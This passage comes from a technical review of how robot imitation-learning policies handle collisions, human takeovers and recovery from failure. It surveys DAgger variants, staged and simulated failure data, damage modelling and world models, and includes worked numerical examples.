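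Stopping keeps the robot on the path it was following. Chen and colleagues had an AI agent write small programs that watched for people while the policy ran and halted the arm when necessary. With these programs, the same mug and towel policies succeeded in 13 of 20 runs in which a hand blocked the arm. The policies needed no new demonstrations, presumably because the scene looked familiar again once the hand had gone. Each check took about a quarter of a second, during which an arm moving at 20 cm a second travels 5 cm.

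But a stationary arm may still be in the person's way, and the task can't continue until they leave. Moving the arm aside solves that problem. If the controller swings the box 30 cm away from a reaching hand, nobody gets hurt, but the box is now somewhere no operator ever carried it. Although the policy made no mistake, it is as far off course as if it had drifted there, and its own errors can compound from that point.

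In *Interactive Diffusion Policy*, Son, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a real arm that picks up an object and puts it down elsewhere. They point out that earlier remedies, including DAgger and DART, were designed for off-course states caused by the policy's own errors. Their policy learned from 100 demonstrations with no obstacles. Sensors along the arm detect nearby objects through changes in an electric field, with an error of about 2 cm. In their tests, the arm used these sensors to avoid a glass object and an object hidden behind the arm. It hit both when it relied on a depth camera.

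A low-level controller combines the policy's target with the sensor readings. In one dimension, its command is a weighted average,

acceleration = (m₁a₁ + m₂a₂)/(m₁ + m₂),

where a₁ leads towards the policy's target, a₂ leads away from the obstacle, and m₁ and m₂ are their weights. As the obstacle gets closer, m₂ grows. For example, let a₁ be 1, a₂ be −2 and m₁ be 1. When m₂ is 0.1, the result is about 0.7 and the arm still heads for its target. When m₂ is 4, the result is −1.4 and the arm backs away.

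Another part of the system afterwards guides the robot back to familiar situations. It compares the current camera images, in the compressed form the policy uses, with those in the demonstrations. If even the closest match is too different, it steers the policy towards actions that should make the scene look familiar again. This requires a model that predicts the result of each action, including actions in places the demonstrations never reached.

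This predictive model learns from the recovery data, while the policy still learns only from the 100 clean demonstrations. To collect the recovery data, the team let partly trained policies run while an obstacle approached at unpredictable moments. The controller moved the arm aside, and if the policy then stalled, an operator guided the robot until it could continue.

Son and colleagues tested three versions from eight positions in which avoidance had left the arm, with ten trials from each position.

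| Guidance after avoidance | Task completed |
|---|---|
| None | 25.0% |
| Predictive model trained on runs of partly trained policies | 63.8% |
| Predictive model trained on the recovery data | 91.3% |

The middle row suggests that a policy's experience of its own errors only partly prepares it for the states that avoidance produces. The recovery data also include the operator's guidance, which may account for some of the further gain.

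The 91.3% is the success rate for resuming the task in trials that began after the obstacle had gone. It does not measure how often the robot avoids a collision or completes a whole run with someone nearby. For complete runs, Son and colleagues show representative trials with two kinds of obstacle, one that moved continuously and one that appeared suddenly. A version of the system that only stopped for obstacles ran out of time because the obstacle stayed close. A version that moved aside without guidance avoided both obstacles, but this led it to strike the work surface in one trial and drop the object in the other. The full system completed the task in both trials.

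Beaudin and colleagues saw a different failure when they added a safeguard to their bin-filling robot. The safeguard prevented every collision in 25 runs, but the success rate fell to 44%. In the failed runs, the policy kept moving the arm back toward the cylinder after the safeguard pushed it away, because no demonstration included a path around it.

### Whether missing data are the cause

Policies also behave unsafely when nothing unusual has happened. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated runs for violations such as contact forces above 200 newtons or moving an unrelated object by more than 5 mm. Fifteen policies completed over 90% of their LIBERO tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their runs contained a violation. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs contained one, depending on the policy. These results alone do not show that missing data caused the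 violations. Training minimises errors in the predicted actions, not contact force, and a task counts as complete however roughly the robot did it. The demonstrations may include the same rough contacts. Some tasks may also require contact that counts as a violation, since every successful run of one drawer task contained one, whichever policy was used. In other cases, the policy could already produce safer behaviour. Training π0.5 to prefer its own safe successes to its unsafe ones raised the share of safe runs on one set of tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%.

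A better test adds the missing data and keeps everything else the same. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) recorded 164 hours of demonstrations in which a person shares the workspace with a two-armed robot. The operator pulled the robot's arms back whenever a collision seemed imminent, so the recordings include examples of giving way. The team then trained π0.5 and another VLA on four of the tasks, using either these demonstrations or similar ones with no person present, with the same operator, setting and amount of training. For both models, recordings with a person helped most in sorting waste and packing boxes, where the human and the robot worked side by side. They made little difference to π0.5 when it served a doughnut that the written instruction had already identified. One would expect this pattern if the missing data were a cause, although each success rate comes from only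 20 trials.

Zhou and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They trained policies on 300 simulated demonstrations per task, with or without a person. Training with a person raised average success around people from 10% to 15% and left success on the ordinary tasks almost unchanged, at 41% instead of 42%. When a real arm had to empty a bin while a person did part of the job, it raised success from 4 runs in 30 to 10. When a person held or inspected an object the robot needed, no run succeeded with either kind of training.

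These policies failed more than half of the ordinary tasks, and a robot that cannot reliably empty a bin alone will not do it reliably with someone reaching in. But greater skill did not make the policies safer. Zhou and colleagues also compared four kinds of policy trained on demonstrations with people in all 37 tasks. The one that succeeded most often, π0, completed 19% of its runs and hit the person in 21%. A simpler policy completed 10% and hit the person in 10%.

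## Whether corrective data can be gathered without causing harm

DAgger collects labels in the states that a partly trained policy reaches. To learn what to do when a heavy box is 2 cm from a shelf, the robot first has to carry the box there under a policy that has not yet learned to steer away. On a real robot, a person or an automatic system has to take control before the policy causes harm, and the timing of the takeover determines which states end up in the data.

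### Who decides when to take over

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) designed *HG-DAgger* to produce better labels as well as safer runs. The policy runs until the expert judges that it has entered an unsafe state. She then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control, and only her actions during the takeover enter the dataset. In the original DAgger, the expert's steering may have no effect on the car, or may take effect only at random moments, which feels like a lag in the controls. People steer differently when controls lag, which makes their labels worse.

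Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with parked cars about 30 metres apart. The parked cars existed only in software, so hitting one did no damage. Each policy drove a real test car for roughly a kilometre. The behaviour-cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The team cautions that this was too little driving for statistical significance.

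HG-DAgger requires someone to watch the robot constantly. Kelly and colleagues consider it unsuitable wherever a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react.

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) uses a second neural network to decide when the expert should drive. In this method, called SafeDAgger, the network predicts from the camera image whether the policy's steering will differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If so, the expert drives, and the expert labels only these flagged images. In a racing simulator, the policy drove perfectly on three test tracks after three rounds, while ordinary DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of labels. Even the first policy, trained only on demonstrations, drove perfectly as long as the expert took over when the network flagged an error. In those runs,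 the expert drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

Zhang and Cho conclude that a policy can learn this way "without any catastrophic experience". But their expert was a program that read the simulator's internal state and could take over instantly. A human supervisor would need advance warning, and Zhang and Cho saw a similar trend when they trained a version that predicts errors one second ahead. The takeover rule compares only steering, so a policy that failed to brake would not trigger a takeover unless it also steered wrongly.

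Disagreement with the expert is a poor measure of danger, since the same error can be harmless in open space and serious during a grasp. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates novelty and risk instead. Novelty is the disagreement among several copies of the policy. Risk is 1 − Q, where Q is the estimated chance, discounted for delay, that the policy will complete the task from its current state. The software calls the supervisor when either estimate exceeds its threshold. The supervisor specifies how often she is willing to step in, for example on 1% of time steps, and the software sets each threshold so that 1% of the values seen so far exceed it.

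Hoque and colleagues compared the three rules on a simulated task in which the robot threads a ring over a peg. The last two columns cover only successful training runs.

| Method | What triggers a takeover | Successes in 100 runs without help | Takeovers per training run | Human actions per training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nothing | 24 | None | None |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted error | 24 | 3.89 | 19.8 |
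| HG-DAgger | The human's judgement | 57 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 73 | 0.88 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger called on the supervisor least often but kept her in control longer, so some of its advantage may come from the extra labels. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around pegs, it succeeded in 12 of 15 runs and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show which is better. Its clearer benefit was that it demanded less of the supervisor's attention. When ten people each supervised three simulated robots, they averaged 9.2 completed tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, which required them to watch all three robots at once.

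Neither the novelty estimate nor the risk estimate measures harm. The estimated risk is low when a robot is on course to finish its task, even if its arm is swinging towards somebody's head. Novelty can be low too, as Ahmed and Begum found it was just before failures. Hoque and colleagues mention moving a fork close to a person's mouth, which a feeding robot does at every meal.

### How people collect interventions now

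Human takeover is now a common way to improve VLAs. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) records the correction, the last few steps before the takeover and the operator's description of the problem. A vision-language model turns these records into a short program with a condition for when the correction applies and a penalty for violating it. If a mug has hit a coffee machine, for example, the program might penalise getting too close to the machine while the robot puts the mug down. The unchanged VLA proposes several action chunks, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest predicted penalty. With only 5 to 8 corrections per task, robots averaged 61.0% progress on real tasks, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

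This method partly makes up for slow human reactions. It sets its alarm threshold at the lowest violation found in the steps just before any takeover, so the alarm would have gone off before the operator acted. The threshold still depends on when operators became worried, and the robot may have been 3 cm or 30 cm from a collision at that point.

Corrections also vary in quality. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad data, and cites evidence that the robot's hand can jump at takeover if it doesn't match the operator's. Beside a shelf, that jump could cause the collision the operator was trying to prevent. *WALL-SS* (2026), which trains a model to predict video of a robot's actions, counts a takeover as a successful recovery only if there is other evidence of success. Its data include corrections that start from the state the policy reached and others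 made after a rollback, which is similar to how Hu and colleagues' operators rewound the robot.

Some teams automate the takeover. *InfraVLA* (Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues, 2026) does so for a wheeled robot in a simulated warehouse. When the policy strays too far from a demonstrated path, a route planner takes over at a random point between the last step on the path and the step that crossed the limit. The random timing yields both early corrections and the late ones that a careful person would avoid supplying. The team used this method only in simulation and trained its real four-legged robot on ordinary demonstrations. *UniIntervene* (2026) automates the correction using a memory of past interventions, but warns that the method may be less reliable for kinds of failure missing from that memory.

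### What a careful supervisor never records

Suppose an arm moves straight towards an obstacle at 0.5 metres a second, and the supervisor needs 0.7 seconds to notice the danger and take control. The arm travels 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 metres before she can affect it. If it then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs another 0.5²/2 = 0.125 metres to stop. To prevent a collision, she therefore has to see the danger when the obstacle is still almost half a metre away, and at that distance the arm may not be doing anything wrong. The 0.7 seconds is an assumption, and someone who is tired or watching three robots would probably take longer.

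The operator has more time to react when the box drifts sideways. If it drifts towards the shelf at 3 cm a second as it passes, it gets only about 2 cm closer before she reacts. She can let the clearance shrink to 5 cm and still correct the drift, so human takeover works much better for slow drift than for an arm heading directly at something.

Her reaction time also varies. If it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, the arm's stopping point varies by 5 cm. To limit collisions to one in 1,000 takeovers, she must aim to stop the arm about 15 cm from the obstacle. About one takeover in 390 then ends within 2 cm of the obstacle without touching it. Recording 100 such near-collisions would require about 39,000 takeovers and cause about 39 collisions.

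Slowing the arm reduces the danger. At 7 cm a second, it travels only about 5 cm during reaction and braking combined. But a heavy box sways less at that speed and the arm stops almost at once, so a correction that works at 7 cm a second may fail at 50 cm a second.

A careful supervisor's data therefore teach the policy to correct early, before it reaches the hazard. This is useful because a policy that turns away at 30 cm will seldom come within 2 cm, but it does not help when a hand suddenly appears 5 cm from the arm. The supervisor also makes fewer corrections as the policy improves. In the last round of HG-DAgger's training, Kelly and colleagues collected fewer labels than planned because the policy was already avoiding hazards on its own.

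Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intervention-Robust VLA* that collecting data to cover safety-critical situations is often impractical on real robots. They leave last-moment responses to a safety filter that changes unsafe actions while the robot runs. They then train the policy on varied successful demonstrations so that it can continue from wherever the filter leaves the robot. In real-world tests, up to 90% of runs finished both safely and successfully, compared with 0% for policies trained on ordinary demonstrations. This approach avoids the need to demonstrate near-collisions, but it relies on the filter to recognise them.

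### When the damage cannot be undone

Gao and colleagues point out that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan. DAgger's bound is J(expert) + uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost. No expert can deliver a box that has burst, so in such cases u can be nearly as large as T, which makes the bound hardly better than the one for behaviour cloning.

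Because u is a maximum, a single irreversible action anywhere in the task is enough to raise it, even if the expert could easily repair every other mistake. Counting the two kinds of mistake separately gives a more useful figure. In the 500-step task with an error rate of 0.001, suppose 99 in 100 mistakes cost at most 20 steps each, and the other one can cost all 500. The same derivation then limits the extra cost to

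500 × (0.00099 × 20 + 0.00001 × 500) ≈ 12 steps.

Irreversible mistakes are 1% of the mistakes here but account for a fifth of the bound. A team would want to reduce them first, but DAgger does not prioritize them.

Reducing drops requires labels from just before a box falls, when the load has begun to shift but the robot can still tighten its grip, slow down or set the box on a table. An expert can demonstrate all three actions, and the box stays intact if she succeeds.

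Acting safely after a drop is a separate skill. The robot should probably stop, keep its arm away from anyone who comes to pick up the pieces, and call for help. Once the box has burst, a cost function that counts only failed deliveries assigns the same remaining cost to every action, even one that hits the person clearing up, so the designer has to add a penalty for that harm. Data for this skill are easy to collect safely, because an operator can put an empty, broken box on the floor and start recording from there.

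### Staged failures

Operators can also set up the aftermath of mistakes that the robot can repair. In *RePO-VLA* (2026), they steer a real robot until, for example, an object has partly slipped or the robot's two arms are misaligned, and then demonstrate how to recover. The recordings capture real friction and contact, which simulators often get wrong. The operators know what is about to happen, so their reaction time matters less than in a takeover. But they choose the failures, which may differ from those the policy would cause.

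Staging failures on a robot is slow because someone has to set up each failure, check it, teleoperate the correction and reset the equipment. For *EgoRecovery*, Ge and colleagues used people who made the corrections with their own hands, wearing a camera on the head and one on each wrist. These operators set up a failure, such as a misaligned disk, recorded only the correction, and moved on to the next. With setup, resets and discarded attempts included in the time, they collected 516.5 accepted recoveries per operator hour, compared with 49.0 by teleoperation. At those rates, 300 human recoveries take about 35 minutes and 50 robot recoveries take about an hour.

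A human hand does not move like a gripper, so the method transfers only "corrective intent", meaning the timing and size of the remaining correction. The robot learns the direction and the contact from its own recordings. A second output of the network estimates whether the robot needs to recover, and reduces the influence of the human data when it does not.

Ge and colleagues tested each policy on real robots, in 80 runs starting from failure states across the four tabletop tasks described earlier. Every policy also learned from 50 ordinary robot demonstrations. With 300 human recoveries and no robot recoveries, the robots recovered in only 8.8% of runs. Mixing the human recoveries with 50 robot recoveries raised this to 71.2%, and the full method reached 85.0%. A policy trained on 80 robot recoveries, which Ge and colleagues count as the same collection effort, reached 60.0%. With 20 robot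 recoveries and 600 human ones, the full method reached 75.0%. Human recordings can therefore add a lot to a small set of robot recoveries, but they do not replace it.

This is the strongest evidence that staged data transfers to real robots, but it covers a narrow range of failures. The test states were all missed attempts that the robot could retry, such as a brush not yet in its tube or rubbish still on the table, and they were the same types of failure as in the training data. If the robot dropped the brush or disk out of reach, the run ended as a failure. The results support staging as a way to teach second attempts, but they do not show whether it would teach a robot to avoid injuring someone.

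### Simulated drops and collisions

Accidents in a simulator cause no physical damage, so researchers can stage as many as they need. In *SafeCasa*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) edited safe demonstrations of household tasks so that they went wrong. They made the gripper open too early, disturbed the grasp so that the object slipped on the way, or placed an obstacle in the arm's path. People using virtual-reality controllers added collisions between the gripper and its target, as well as runs that avoided an obstacle. The dataset has 1,115 runs, both safe and unsafe.

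The team also ran a pretrained policy in the simulator and labelled 520 of its runs by hand. Eighty-three were unsafe, and 41 of those still counted as task successes, for example because a dropped object happened to land in the right place. Collecting corrections only after failed runs would therefore miss about half of the unsafe runs.

Edited accidents differ from the ones a policy causes. Early release makes up 38% of the unsafe training runs in SafeCasa but only 6% of the policy's unsafe runs (5 of 83). This mismatch is another form of covariate shift and may have limited how much the data helped. Kim and colleagues trained vision-language models on the data to recognise unsafe runs. On edited and teleoperated runs, one model's F1 score, which penalises both missed hazards and false alarms, rose from 60 to 75 out of 100. On the policy's own runs, it rose only from 51 to 55. The test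 was also easier than live monitoring, because for each unsafe run the model received frames centred on the accident. Kim and colleagues have not yet used the models to train a robot policy and did not test them on a real robot.

For a smashed box to count for more than a clumsy grasp, the simulator has to represent damage. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give every object and the robot a health value that starts at 100 and can only fall. At each step, contact reduces it by

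Λ × max(αF₁ + βF₂ − E, 0),

where F₁ is the contact force along the object's acceleration, as in an impact, and F₂ is the force across it, as in squeezing. E is the load that the object can bear, and α, β and Λ depend on how fragile it is. If α and β are 1, Λ is 0.5 and E is 100 newtons, a knock of 160 newtons costs 30 points. Since no later action restores health, the damage is as permanent as it would be in reality. The team used the signal to warn people while they recorded demonstrations in the simulator and to train policies that cause less damage. They also report safer behaviour when they transferred some of these policies to the real world.

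There is little evidence on how well recovery policies trained in simulation work on real robots. *ReCoVLA* (2026) trains such policies in simulation and runs them on a real robot without further training, but only for failures that the team has already reproduced in the simulator. It tests them on three tabletop tasks, with 20 trials per task for each method. On six real tasks, *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) reports 15 successes in 30 trials for its recovery training, compared with 12 and 11 for two alternatives. These are too few trials to show a difference. The recovery training had a larger advantage in simulation. Some of the real runs ended in physical states from which no policy could have recovered.

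*Recova* (2026) tries to bring the simulator closer to the real workstation. An AI coding agent builds a simulated copy of the workstation from the robot's recordings and adjusts the contact settings until a replayed motion matches the camera images. The robot can then fail and recover in the copy before it starts work. Adjusting contact makes sense because Ahmed and Begum's simulated scene, which did not model it, missed some real grasp failures.

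Kelly and colleagues' road test suggests a compromise, which is to use a real robot and simulate only the hazard. A driver could let the car come within centimetres of a simulated parked vehicle, or even pass through it, and still record how a real car responds to steering. This was simple to arrange because the policy received the distances to obstacles as numbers. A policy that works from camera images would need a realistic obstacle added to every frame.

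### Generated scenes

World models might supply images of hazardous states. A world model predicts what the cameras will show if the robot takes a given action, so a policy could in principle practise near-collisions in generated video. But these models learn mostly from successful runs and tend to predict success even for actions that fail.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the actions in successful runs, for example by opening the gripper too soon, and carried them out to see which ones failed. A model trained on the standard data gave a success-like score to 80% of 484 simulated failures. Further training on other altered runs cut this to 38% on average across four models. But after this training, one of the four models wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful runs, up from 31%, and it could hardly tell success from failure on a set of longer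 tasks.

The test was repeated with a real arm moving a cup. After training on successful demonstrations alone, the model's predictions for failing actions looked more like success in 27 of 30 cases. After training that included altered runs, this happened in 10 of 30. In simulation, altered runs also taught the model to separate success from failure better than an equal number of the policy's own failures did. An altered run starts from the same situation as a success and differs only in the actions, which may make the effect of those actions easier to learn. The simulation result suggests that a policy's own mistakes are not always the best source of failure data, at least for training a model that predicts outcomes.

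Simulated failures can also improve generated video. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) describes a world model trained on 62,000 simulated trajectories. Its predictions of real failure videos improved by 0.68 decibels, or roughly 14% less squared error per pixel. This modest gain in image accuracy does not show that a policy trained on such videos would act more safely.

Generated failures can also be physically impossible, so *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) recommends checking that they are valid before using them. *FailureGen* (2026) adapts its world model on recordings of both failed and successful runs. Xu and colleagues likewise had to make the real arm fail so they could correct their model's predictions. Failing with a cup does little harm, but nobody would let a loaded arm strike a person to check a prediction, so a generated scene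 of that accident would depend on what the model had learned from much milder accidents.
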